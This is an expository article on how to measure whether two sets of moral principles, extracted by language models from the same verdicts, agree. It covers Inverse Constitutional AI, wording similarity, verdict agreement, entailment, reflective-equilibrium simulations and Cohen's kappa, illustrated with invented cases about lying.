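# Measuring whether two sets of moral principles extracted from the same verdicts agree

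## What two extraction runs produce and how they can be compared

Principle extraction derives general moral rules from verdicts, which are judgments such as "wrong", "permissible" or "answer A is better", each on a particular case. A researcher gives a language model a set of verdicts and asks it to write principles that explain them. The model returns a principle set, a list of general statements in ordinary language that several papers in the field call a "constitution". An extraction run is one complete execution of this procedure. A second run on the same verdicts often returns a different list that fits them about equally well, and someone then has to decide whether the two lists mean the same thing.

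### Why anyone wants principles behind verdicts

In 1971, long before language models, the philosopher John Rawls proposed a method he called reflective equilibrium for finding the principles behind verdicts. A person's judgments about cases are influenced by their history and temperament, so the judgments need further justification. The person therefore looks for general principles that would account for the judgments and extend them to new cases. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one or the other until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to making language models behave as people intend. Extraction uses only half of the method, because it revises the principles but keeps the verdicts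 fixed. It still shares a difficulty that Rawls acknowledged in the full method. Even one person may have no unique equilibrium, because the principles they end up with can depend on the judgments they start from or the course their reflection takes.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), an early computer program for extracting principles from verdicts, expressed them almost entirely in numbers. It worked from ethicists' rulings on cases, such as whether an automated car should take control from its driver. Each option in a case was scored on duties such as preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, and the program searched for thresholds on those scores that reproduced every ruling. From four driving cases it produced a principle with three alternative clauses, one of which prefers an action whenever it scores at least one point better on staying in lane.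 Anderson and Anderson wanted to use such principles to decide, provisionally, cases that no ethicist had ruled on, and to justify a machine's actions by tracing them back through a clause to the original cases. Two such principles stated over the same duties are lists of numbers, so simple arithmetic can find every combination of scores on which they differ, but this method can't be applied to principles that a language model writes as sentences.

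### Inverse Constitutional AI, step by step

Several later papers build on a procedure from Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training technique in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles and those judgments then help to train a model. The inverse problem starts from the judgments and looks for the list. The data here are preferences between chatbot answers, most of them with little moral content: someone saw two answers and picked one. Findeis and colleagues state the goal as

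arg max over c of agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

where c is a candidate list of at most n principles, p_o stands for the original choices, and p_M(c) for the choices that a model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match, or reconstruction accuracy. The M in the formula is easy to overlook. It means that the score belongs to a list together with the model that reads it.

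The procedure has five steps. First, a model receives one pair of answers with the recorded choice and writes several short rules that might explain the choice, each beginning "Select the response that". By default it does this with two prompts, one of which pushes it towards unflattering explanations (for example, that the annotator liked the longer or vaguer answer), because a single prompt had trouble producing both these and other explanations.

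That leaves many candidate principles, many of them nearly identical. The second step turns each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts on similar matters get similar lists. K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around k centres, then sorts the embeddings into clusters. The third step keeps one randomly chosen principle from each cluster.

In the fourth step, a model applies each remaining principle to each pair of answers in the data and votes for the first answer, the second answer, or "not relevant". The fifth step discards principles that don't improve the reconstruction or are relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, five in most of the experiments. In the test of the final list, a model receives the list with a pair of answers and picks one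 answer. It is instructed to choose at random if no principle applies.

Several of these steps involve chance. A language model usually samples its words, so the same pair can yield different candidates on a second try. K-means ordinarily starts from random centres, and the draw in the third step is deliberately random. The researcher's choices also affect which candidates survive. The choice of model to write the candidates probably matters most, but the embedding model, the number of clusters and the wording of the prompts all have some influence.

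Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, object to choosing a principle at random from each cluster. Later steps can discard principles but not rewrite them, so a bad pick stays in the running while better candidates from the same cluster are gone. One candidate in their test runs was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", Sahawiq being a hot sauce. They propose asking for more general principles at the start and keeping the principle nearest the centre of each cluster. This removes the random pick but leaves the other sources of chance. It also made almost no difference to accuracy on unmodified human preference data. On 500 test pairs from a collection about harmless answers, the principles from the original procedure reproduced 60.65 per cent of the choices, and those from two revised versions reproduced 60.55 and 60.75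 per cent, which is too close to choose between the three lists.

Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data. It is lossy because a handful of rules cannot reproduce every choice, and non-unique because quite different lists may reproduce the choices equally well. They connect this non-uniqueness with what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the common situation in which many different models fit one dataset about equally well. They rightly conclude that a principle's success in reconstructing choices does not show that the people who made them were following it.

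### Who extracts, who applies, and how the votes combine

An extracted list of principles must be applied to a case before it yields a verdict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, separate three roles that are usually described as one. One model extracts the principles (the discoverer), a second applies each principle to a case to produce a vote (the annotator), and a combining rule turns the votes into one verdict (the executor). The combining rule may be a majority vote, a decision tree fitted to the votes, or a fixed order of priority in which the most accurate principle that applies decides the case alone. The researcher may instead give the whole list to a model and ask for an overall judgment, which leaves the model to determine which principles matter and how to resolve conflicts between them.

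The combining rule matters a good deal. Clifford and colleagues tested this on preferences between chatbot answers, keeping the principles fixed and comparing a majority vote with a model's overall judgment. The two picked the same answer on 73.4 per cent of test pairs. So two identical lists would appear to disagree on about a quarter of the pairs if a researcher applied one by majority vote and the other by overall judgment.

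The model that applies the principles also adds noise. When the same model applied the same principles twice, at a setting meant to remove randomness from its output, its votes matched only 80.5 per cent of the time, counting just the pairs where it found the principle relevant both times. Votes from different models applying the same principles matched about 72 per cent of the time. The first figure measures repeat agreement, the agreement found when one set of principles is applied twice. Repeat agreement is the natural standard for comparing two sets, since two sets whose votes match about 80 per cent of the time may be as close to each other as one set is to itself.

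A model applying a list is also influenced by preferences that the list doesn't contain. As a control, Henneking and Beger included a deliberately irrelevant set, with rules such as preferring cats to dogs. On the harmlessness data, this set still reproduced 56.6 per cent of the choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The lists extracted from that data did only about four points better. Much of a principle set's apparent success can therefore come from the model's own preferences, and two lists with nothing in common can look alike because the same model applied both. This makes it less surprising that Clifford and colleagues found two models whose lists differed widely in content while their accuracies nearly matched.

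### An example with four verdicts

Real principle sets are long and their data is messy, so a small invented example makes the issues easier to separate. Suppose the record holds four verdicts: lying to get a refund is wrong, lying on a job application is wrong, lying about an affair is wrong, and lying to a suicidal friend about where the pills are is permissible.

One extraction run returns P: "Lying is wrong, unless it is needed to prevent serious harm." Another returns Q: "Lying is wrong, unless the person lied to would accept the lie if they knew the reason." We assume that the friend, looking back, would accept the lie, that the shop, the employer and the deceived partner would not, and that none of the first three lies is needed to prevent serious harm. P and Q then both fit all four verdicts.

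The last two items in the set are variants of P. P* rewords P as "Do not tell people falsehoods, except where only a falsehood will keep someone from being badly hurt." P-minus replaces "unless" in P with "even if", which gives "Lying is wrong, even if it is needed to prevent serious harm."

| Lie | Recorded verdict | P | Q | P* | P-minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get a refund | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
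| On a job application | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| About an affair | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| To a suicidal friend, about the pills | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible | wrong |

P, Q and P* each have a reconstruction accuracy of four out of four. P-minus gets three, so a working procedure should not select it. The example includes P-minus because its wording is nearly identical to P's, but it implies the opposite verdict on the one case that matters. P* shares hardly any vocabulary with P but has the same content, or as close to it as ordinary language allows.

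The record fits P and Q equally well because only one of the four cases contains an exception, and in that case the lie prevents a death and the friend would also accept it. A model asked to explain the verdict can cite either feature. If one run produces both candidates, Inverse Constitutional AI may well put them in the same cluster, since they open with the same words, and the researcher then sees only one of them, chosen at random. If they fall into different clusters, the testing step gives them equal scores. P and Q may still give different verdicts on other cases, where one feature can be present without the other.

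Each of the four sets contains only one principle, so no rule for combining principles is needed. Suppose a run had instead returned two principles, "Do not lie" and "Protect people from serious harm". These conflict in the case of the pills. A majority vote ends in a tie, an order of priority gives the verdict that the first principle on the list requires, and a model's overall judgment depends on the model. P resolves this conflict within a single principle by using the word "unless".

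### Three measures, and what hangs on them

There are three ways to compare two principle sets. Wording similarity is how close the two texts are, scored from shared words, from embeddings, or by a model asked whether they mean much the same (Henneking and Beger had a model rate it from 1 to 10). Verdict agreement is the share of cases on which the two sets give the same verdict. It is most informative on probe cases, which are cases outside the extraction data, because P and Q already agree on the extraction data. Mutual entailment holds when each set follows from the other, so nobody could consistently accept one and reject the other.

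The choice of measure affects whether a researcher concludes that a second run corroborates the first. If the first run gave P and the second gives P*, the researcher has some reason to think the principle comes from the verdicts rather than from chance. If the second gives Q instead, the verdicts do not settle what excuses a lie, and it makes sense to collect verdicts on cases that separate harm from acceptance. P and Q are an example of genuine disagreement, in which two principle sets require different things when read the same way, and the difference is not due to rewording or to noise in applying them.

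A researcher who mistakes P* for a rival to P discards a confirmed result. Mistaking Q for a confirmation of P is probably worse, because people extract principles to use them on new cases. Findeis and colleagues, for example, extracted principles from 100 labelled pairs of chatbot answers and used them to label 1,000 new pairs. If the original labels had fit two rival principles equally well, as the record here fits P and Q, a false confirmation would have affected every new label on which the rivals differ.

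Even a real match between runs is limited evidence. If a model tends to explain exceptions by harm, it may write P in every run, even when Q fits the verdicts about as well. A match between different extracting models is harder to attribute to such a tendency, although models trained on similar text may share it.

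## How agreement in wording, in verdicts and in logic relate to each other

If two principle sets entail each other, they give the same verdict on every case, provided that someone reads both sets in the same way. This is the only case in which agreement on one of the three measures guarantees agreement on another. The example of the four lies gives counterexamples to the other five possible guarantees, once we add two lies that the record did not contain.

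P excuses lies that prevent serious harm and Q excuses lies that the deceived person would accept, so they disagree about some cases. Suppose someone claims to be busy on Saturday to keep a friend's surprise party secret from the friend. The truth would do no serious harm, but the friend will be glad of the lie afterwards, so only Q excuses the lie. Now suppose a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding, and only a lie will save her. The murderer would not accept that lie if he knew the reason for it, so only P excuses this lie.

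| Lie | P | Q | P* | P-minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a suicidal friend, about the pills | permissible | permissible | permissible | wrong |
| To a friend, about a surprise party | wrong | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| To a murderer, about his victim | permissible | wrong | permissible | wrong |

### Which agreement guarantees which

Similar wording guarantees neither equal verdicts nor entailment, since P and P-minus are worded very similarly but give opposite verdicts on the pills. Neither equal verdicts nor mutual entailment guarantees similar wording. P and P* agree in every row, and on an ordinary reading each follows from the other, but they are worded differently. Equal verdicts also don't guarantee entailment. P and Q agree on all four recorded verdicts, yet a person could consistently accept either one and reject the other.

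If P and P* follow from each other, they give the same verdict on every case. Suppose P, together with the facts of a case, yields "wrong". Anyone who accepts P* must also accept P, and so must accept "wrong" here too. The same argument works from P* to P, and for "permissible" as well. A single case on which two sets give different verdicts is therefore enough to show that they don't follow from each other, provided the reader has treated both alike. The surprise party is such a case for P and Q.

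No finite number of matching verdicts can prove that two sets of principles agree in logic. Any list of probe cases leaves out some lie, such as telling a ferry passenger the wrong time for the last crossing. A variant of P that permits this one lie and otherwise copies P would agree with P on every probe case and still contradict it. Marius Baumann's book chapter *Going Algorithmic* discusses an extreme version proposed by the philosopher Benjamin Sachs, a list of dos and don'ts with one entry for each verdict. Such a list can copy any set of verdicts. For the four recorded lies, it would have four entries and perfect reconstruction accuracy, but it would give no verdict on a fifth lie. The philosopher Shelly Kagan dismissed lists of this kind as shopping lists. A limit on the number of principles excludes them from real extraction runs, but it doesn't exclude Q.

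Testing can settle the question if someone restricts both the cases and the principles in advance. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, describe each case by a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the largest share of features on which another case may differ from the centre and still fall under the principle. With five features there are 32 cases and 128 non-trivial principles, so a program can check every case. Checking only some of them can miss a difference between two principles. A principle with a tolerance of 0.8 covers every case except the exact opposite of its centre, so two such principles with different centres agree on 30 of the 32 cases. For principles in ordinary language, nobody has a complete list of cases to check.

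### What it takes to read two sets alike

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the rule "minimize harm". A model may count only physical harm, or also include harm to feelings and reputation, and may switch between the two unpredictably. P and P* could have the same problem. Suppose a lie stops a fraudster from taking someone's life savings. A model applying them might count financial ruin as "serious harm" but reserve "badly hurt" for injuries. It would then permit the lie under P and forbid it under P*, although a reader who gave both phrases the same meaning would find no difference between P and P*.

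He and colleagues tried rewriting ambiguous rules and instructing models how to interpret rules, using 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Both remedies made a panel of models more consistent in judging whether the rules had been followed. The result may not carry over to moral dilemmas, because the scenarios came from everyday chatbot exchanges.

Instructions can't remove the problem entirely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who pointed out that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they are also general rules in general words and need interpreting too. In practice, reading two sets of principles the same way means having the same model apply both, with the same definitions and instructions, and accepting some remaining noise.

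*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also proposes adding decided cases to show what the principles mean. An extraction run already has these in its recorded verdicts. But if the model applying the principles also saw those verdicts, it could copy them, and rival sets would look more alike than they are.

### Stronger sets and silent sets

One set of principles can entail another without being entailed by it. Let P-plus consist of P and a second principle: "Breaking a promise is wrong, unless only breaking it will prevent serious harm." P follows from P-plus, but P-plus doesn't follow from P, which doesn't cover promises. P-plus is stronger because it gives every verdict that P gives and some more, so the two can differ only on cases where P gives no verdict. If P gave a verdict on every case, a stronger set could add none, and one-way entailment would guarantee equal verdicts on every case.

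How a researcher treats silence can change the measured agreement a good deal. If the researcher drops the cases on which either set is silent, P and P-plus agree completely. In the test that Findeis and colleagues used, the model chooses at random when no principle applies. Suppose two in five probe cases concern promises, the rest concern lies, and each case has two possible verdicts. P and P-plus would then match on all the lies and, by chance, on about half the promises, for a total of about 80 per cent. A set that contradicted P-plus on one case in five would get the same score.

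It isn't always obvious whether a set gives a verdict on a case. The table uses the ordinary reading of "unless", on which a lie that prevents serious harm is permissible, so P contradicts P-minus, under which every lie is wrong. A stricter reader could take "unless" only to limit the prohibition, leaving open whether such lies are wrong. P would then give no verdict on the pills, and P-minus would entail P, but not the reverse. Anyone who asks a model to judge entailment should specify which reading to use.

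### Why a list is not yet a rule

The principles "Do not lie" and "Protect people from serious harm" conflict in the pills case. If both are strict, the list forbids the lie and also requires it. In classical logic, a contradiction entails everything, so given the facts of the pills case, this list entails every principle, including P-minus and its denial. If two lists each contradicted themselves on the same case, they would entail each other given its facts, however little they had in common.

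A more charitable reading treats the two principles as what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties. Each counts for or against an act, and it becomes binding only if no other duty outweighs it. The principles then no longer contradict each other, but they yield no verdict until someone supplies the weights. As *Going Algorithmic* explains, a theorist who wants to match a set of verdicts can say that the duty to keep promises outweighs the others in one case and not in the next.

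Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, make the missing part explicit. They represent a moral theory by two things: the properties that matter in a given context, and a weighing relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which. The permissible options in a context K are

R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x,K) ⊵ N(y,K) for all y in [K]}

where [K] contains the available options, N(x,K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has, and ⊵ means "outweighs or ties with". With the pills, the options are lying and telling the truth. Lying has the property "is a lie", and telling the truth has the property "lets serious harm happen". The two principles identify these properties but provide no ⊵.

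If avoiding harm takes priority, the formula permits only the lie, and if avoiding lies takes priority, it permits only the truth. If ⊵ doesn't rank the two, the formula permits neither. Dietrich and List also consider a variant in which an option is permissible unless another strictly outweighs it, and in this last case that variant would permit both. So the same two sentences are compatible with all four possible answers.

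A fixed order of priority solves the problem in this case. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for building checkable ethical properties into AI systems, includes a version of the murderer's question in which an attacker asks for a person's location. Protection of life ranks above truthfulness, so the lie is the better action. The lie still counts as a violation of truthfulness, because the exception comes from the ranking and not from the truthfulness rule. If two actions involve the same violations at every level of priority, the framework classifies the choice as underdetermined by the principles.

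If protection from serious harm ranks first, the two-principle list condemns exactly the lies that P condemns. The list is still stronger than P, because it requires lying to the suicidal friend, while P only permits it. A researcher who records only whether each lie is wrong or permissible would miss this difference.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that principles can't determine which of them takes priority in a case. That is true of an unranked list, but its author can add a ranking. The paper's deeper objection is that some values can't be measured on a common scale, so no single ranking is right everywhere. If so, a ranking that fits the recorded verdicts may fail on the next case. Either way, two runs that return the same unranked principles have not yet returned the same rule.

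### The same verdicts for different reasons

Principles often include reasons, and two that do can give the same verdict on every possible case without either entailing the other. For example, one version of P might add that the lies it condemns are wrong because they damage trust, and another that they are wrong because they use the deceived person as a tool. Neither addition changes P's verdicts. Philosophers disagree about whether two such principles conflict.

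Much of the recent debate concerns Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), which argues that the best versions of three rival traditions agree on which acts are wrong. These are Kantian ethics, consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes) and contractualism (which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject). Parfit wrote that their defenders are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, accepts this for the sake of argument but replies that a moral theory also has to explain what makes acts right. A consequentialist and a Kantian can agree about every act and still disagree about this. The consequentialist thinks a right act is right because it has the best outcome, and the Kantian thinks it is right because everyone could follow the principle behind it.

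James Dreier takes the opposite view. A consequentialist can copy the verdicts of nearly any plausible theory by counting whatever matters in that theory as a consequence. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the copy counts a broken promise as a bad outcome. Dreier thinks the copy and the original differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit, because calling an outcome good adds nothing to the claim that we should choose it.

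*Going Algorithmic* answers with an example from Frances Kamm, who bases the ban on harming people on their inviolability, a moral status that no action can give or take away. The consequentialist copy forbids the same acts, but it has to base the ban on violations being bad outcomes, which isn't what Kamm claims. Explanations also have a direction, since two features might always occur together while only one makes an act wrong. Dreier could respond by rewriting the explanations in terms of consequences too, and Baumann admits having no conclusive refutation. Baumann's case rests partly on most philosophers finding it implausible that only verdicts matter.

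A researcher who wants to label new cases loses nothing by treating the two versions of P as one, but someone who wants to justify a machine's decisions, as Anderson and Anderson did, needs to know which reason the principle gives. If genuine disagreement means a difference in what two sets require, then pairs like this, which differ only in their reasons, don't count as disagreeing.

Nobody can check every possible case, though, and different reasons are a good clue to where verdicts might differ. Someone who condemns lies because they damage trust may be tempted to excuse a lie that will never be discovered. P and Q began as two explanations of the same verdict.

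### Simulations in which a program can compute sameness

Whether one ordinary sentence follows from another is often a matter of judgment. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) avoids this by building a formal model of Rawls's method in which every inference is explicit. The model revises verdicts as well as principles, so it isn't a model of extraction. But it lets researchers compute whether two outcomes are the same, as Freivogel did in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023).

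The model has a fixed pool of sentences with their negations, and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. An agent's commitments are the sentences the agent accepts. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool that serve as principles, and its closure is everything that follows from it. Freivogel illustrates this with four sentences:

- s1: A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages.
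- s2: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- s3: A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five.
- s4: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

The sentence s4 implies s1, s3 and the negation of s2, so the closure of a theory containing only s4 is s1, not-s2, s3 and s4. An agent who starts out accepting s1, s2 and s3 can't adopt this theory without a conflict over s2.

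The model scores each combination of commitments C and theory T, given the initial commitments C₀, by

Z = α_A · A(C,T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C|C₀)

A, for account, measures how closely the commitments match the theory's closure. S, for systematicity, is higher for theories with few principles and many consequences. F, for faithfulness, measures how well the initial commitments survive. Freivogel's main weights are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The program picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. In the trolley example it settles on s4 as the only principle, and the agent gives up the view that the bystander may divert the trolley. This is a full equilibrium because no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and the commitments match the theory's closure exactly.

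Sometimes two theories score equally well. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with seven sentences, renumbered here. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4. An agent who initially accepts sentences 3 to 7 can end up with either 1 or 2 as the sole principle. The starting point gives no reason to prefer either, so the program picks one at random.

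To find out how often this happens, Freivogel generated 13,000 structures, each with seven sentences, between five and eight random arguments, and two random sets of initial commitments. This gave 26,000 setups. The program followed every branch at each tie. Of the setups, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these had a unique outcome. The other 3,181, or 23 per cent, reached several outcomes from the same start. This is the closest counterpart to repeating an extraction run on one set of verdicts.

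Different starts led to the same outcome much less often. Both starts had exactly one outcome in 2,444 pairs, and the two outcomes matched in 648 of those pairs (about 27 per cent). Across five choices of weights, the share of unique outcomes from a single start stayed between 77 and 83 per cent, while the share of matching pairs varied more, from 15 to 34 per cent.

The sentences in these simulations are symbols without content, and the program applies each theory without error, so differences between outcomes can't be due to misreading, rewording or noise. The simulations therefore show that inference and trade-offs alone can produce several equally good outcomes from one start. They don't show how often this happens with moral principles, whose logical connections are not random and which involve far more than seven sentences. Freivogel also chose the main weights because they often led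 to full equilibria. The simulations can't test wording similarity, because the symbols have no wording to compare.

In a quite different model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that agents who began with the same principle could end up with different ones because they resolved conflicts between principle and intuition differently. The agents consider cases one at a time. When an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with its principle, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, or change the principle's centre or tolerance.

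Freivogel also measures a weaker form of agreement than identity, using a distinction by the philosopher Folke Tersman. Two systems of belief are incompatible if one implies that something in the other is false. They merely differ if one contains something that the other lacks. P and Q are incompatible, while P and P-plus only differ. In the simulations, two positions are compatible if an agent could accept both together without violating any of the arguments. Among 7,368 pairs of outcomes, 31 per cent were compatible, compared with 7 per cent of the pairs of starting positions that led to them. Part of this rise occurs because an inconsistent starting position is incompatible with everything, while a full equilibrium is always consistent.

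A second measure gives degrees of similarity. Each sentence in the pool adds 2 points if the two positions contradict each other on it, and 1 point if exactly one of them is silent on it. Freivogel divides the total by twice the number of sentences and subtracts the result from 1. Average similarity rose from 0.46 at the start to 0.57 at the end.

The two equally good outcomes in Beisbart and colleagues' example contradict each other on four sentences, and on two more, only one of them accepts or rejects the sentence. They therefore lose 10 of 14 points, for a similarity of 0.29. But two positions lose no points on sentences that neither accepts or rejects, so the measure can overstate the similarity of positions with little content. If one position accepts only the first of seven unconnected sentences and another accepts only the second, they have nothing in common and still score 0.86.

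## Scoring agreement in verdicts on probe cases

In Freivogel's simulations, a program can work out everything a theory implies. To compare the verdicts of P and Q, however, a researcher has to give a model cases to judge and count how often its answers under P and Q match.

### The procedure

The researcher chooses the probe cases and describes each one without hinting at a verdict. An applying model reads a case together with the first principle set and answers "wrong", "permissible" or "this set does not settle the case". The same model reads the case with the second set in a separate call, so it can't adjust one answer to the other. The instructions, definitions and combining rule stay the same throughout. Models can favour an option because of its place in the prompt. Clifford and colleagues reduced this effect by swapping the order of the chatbot answers in their data, and a researcher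 can vary which verdict the instructions mention first.

Verdict agreement is then

A = (number of cases with the same verdict under both sets) / n

where n is the number of probes. This score compares whole lists, unlike an F1 overlap, which measures how many single principles of one list reappear in the other. Its precision depends on n. As Athreya and Malladi (2026) note in *More Accurate, Less Human*, a comparison of vision models with people, the 95 per cent interval around a share of matches extends at most 1.96/(2√n) to either side. That is 11 points with 80 cases and about 4 with 500.

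Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call such measures functional because they compare only the outputs for given inputs. They work even without access to a model's internals, but a high score on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

### How much accuracy leaves open

It is tempting to assume that two sets with high reconstruction accuracy must largely agree with each other. Suppose the probes have recorded verdicts, every verdict is either "wrong" or "permissible", and the two sets reproduce shares a and b of them. With only two possible verdicts, the sets agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. Let x be the share of cases on which both are right. The first set alone is right on a − x of the cases and the second alone on b − x, so they agree on

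1 − (a − x) − (b − x) = 1 − a − b + 2x

The overlap x can't exceed the smaller of a and b, so agreement is at most 1 − |a − b|. If a + b is at least 1, x can't be smaller than a + b − 1, so agreement is at least a + b − 1. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the same limits for comparisons between image classifiers and people. A proof in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses the triangle inequality, which gives the lower limit directly because it implies that the rate at which two sets disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates.

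Two sets that are each 95 per cent accurate must agree on at least 90 per cent of cases. At the accuracies common in preference data, the possible range of agreement is much wider. The lists that Clifford and colleagues extracted with the original procedure reproduced an average of 64.5 per cent of unseen choices between chatbot answers when a model gave an overall judgment. Two lists with that accuracy could agree on anything from 29 to 100 per cent of those choices.

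A study of medical images shows how much of this range can occur in practice. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of image collection and network design. The 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer, and almost none of them differed significantly in accuracy. Yet the share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2 per cent for one design on blood cells to 50 per cent for another on breast ultrasound. The disagreements were concentrated on particular images. The pattern may be different for moral verdicts, but the limits above follow from arithmetic and so still apply.

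### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement also depends on how often each set gives each verdict. Suppose a researcher tests P and Q on 200 lies. Forty prevent serious harm and would be acceptable to the deceived person, 20 have only the first feature, 20 have only the second, and 120 have neither.

| | Q permits | Q forbids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P permits | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| P forbids | 20 | 120 | 140 |
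| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

P and Q agree on 160 of the 200 lies, or 0.80. But two unrelated sets that each permitted 30 per cent of lies would also agree quite often. They would both permit 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the cases and both forbid 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, for a chance agreement of 0.58. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for comparing human raters, measures the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

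κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The score is 1 when the verdicts are identical, 0 when agreement is at chance level, and negative when agreement is below chance.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete interpretation of kappa. If both sets permit equally often, kappa is the share of one set's verdicts that would have to be copied from the other to produce the observed agreement, with the rest drawn at random at the same permission rate. P and Q therefore agree as much as they would if 52 per cent of Q's verdicts on the lies were copied from P and the rest were drawn at random at that rate.

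Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that in tests of 21 language models as judges of chatbot answers, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points above kappa. The best judge had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

Chance agreement is calculated from an assumed model of how raters would answer if they had nothing in common, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out. Cohen's version keeps the two raters' permission rates separate, while an older one by William Scott pools them. The two versions give the same result for P and Q, whose rates are equal. When rates are unequal, Cohen's version can oddly give a higher kappa to the pair whose rates differ more. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare tables with the same raw agreement of 0.60. Kappa is 0.13 where the raters say yes to 60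 and 70 per cent of cases, and 0.26 where they say yes to 60 and 30 per cent. The second pair scores higher because raters with such different rates would agree less often by chance.

If one set of moral principles permits twice as many acts as the other, the two differ in content, and that difference shouldn't raise the agreement score. Scott's version also fits this case because two runs of one procedure on the same verdicts do have a common source. Whichever version researchers choose, they should also report each set's permission rate.

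Unequal permission rates also cap kappa. If the rates differ by d, agreement is at most 1 − d and kappa is at most (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives this limit on kappa for differences in accuracy, and the same algebra applies to permission rates. With a gap of 20 percentage points, kappa cannot exceed 0.62.

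Kappa is less precise than the raw share. For the 200 lies, the usual large-sample formula gives kappa a 95 per cent interval from about 0.39 to 0.65. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly draws n cases from the n probes, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. The middle 95 per cent of these scores form the interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases.

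### When nearly all verdicts are alike

Now suppose the researcher samples 100 lies from everyday life. Five prevent serious harm, the deceived person would accept another five, and the remaining 90 fit neither description. P and Q both forbid the 90, and each permits five that the other forbids. The table compares the results with those for the first 200 lies.

| | 200 lies | 100 everyday lies |
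|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.58 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Agreement on "permissible" | 0.67 | 0 |
| Agreement on "wrong" | 0.86 | 0.95 |

P and Q haven't changed, but raw agreement has gone up and kappa has fallen below zero. Shankar and Bangdiwala use a table with exactly the everyday counts to illustrate a known paradox, in which raters who agree on nearly everything get a low kappa. Several statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa. One, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.89 here. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than kappa.

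For comparing principles, however, the low kappa is more accurate, because P and Q differ only in what excuses a lie, and in this sample they never excuse the same lie. AC1 doesn't reflect this. In another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, raw agreement is again 0.90, but the raters agree on five of the rare verdicts. Kappa rises to 0.44, while AC1 is 0.88, slightly lower than when they agree on none.

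Kappa is still unstable in such samples because it depends on a handful of cases. If P and Q shared one of their five exceptions, kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.16. The last two rows of the table give a separate score for each verdict, as Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein proposed. Agreement on "permissible" is twice the number of cases that both sets permit, divided by the total number of permissions the two sets give. This is 80/120 for the first sample and 0/10 for the second. The separate scores show which verdict the sets agree on less, and the small denominator in the second sample shows how little evidence there is.

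Lopsided verdicts are common in real data. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a study of commercial recommendations by AI models, compares 7,763 failures from OpenAI's models with the same number from Anthropic's. The stage of failure matched in 95.1 per cent of cases. But about 96 per cent of failures in both groups belonged to the first stage, so chance agreement was 93.0 per cent and kappa was 0.29. For the same reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives raw agreement alongside the corrected scores. A researcher who controls the probes can do better by including more cases in which an exception might apply.

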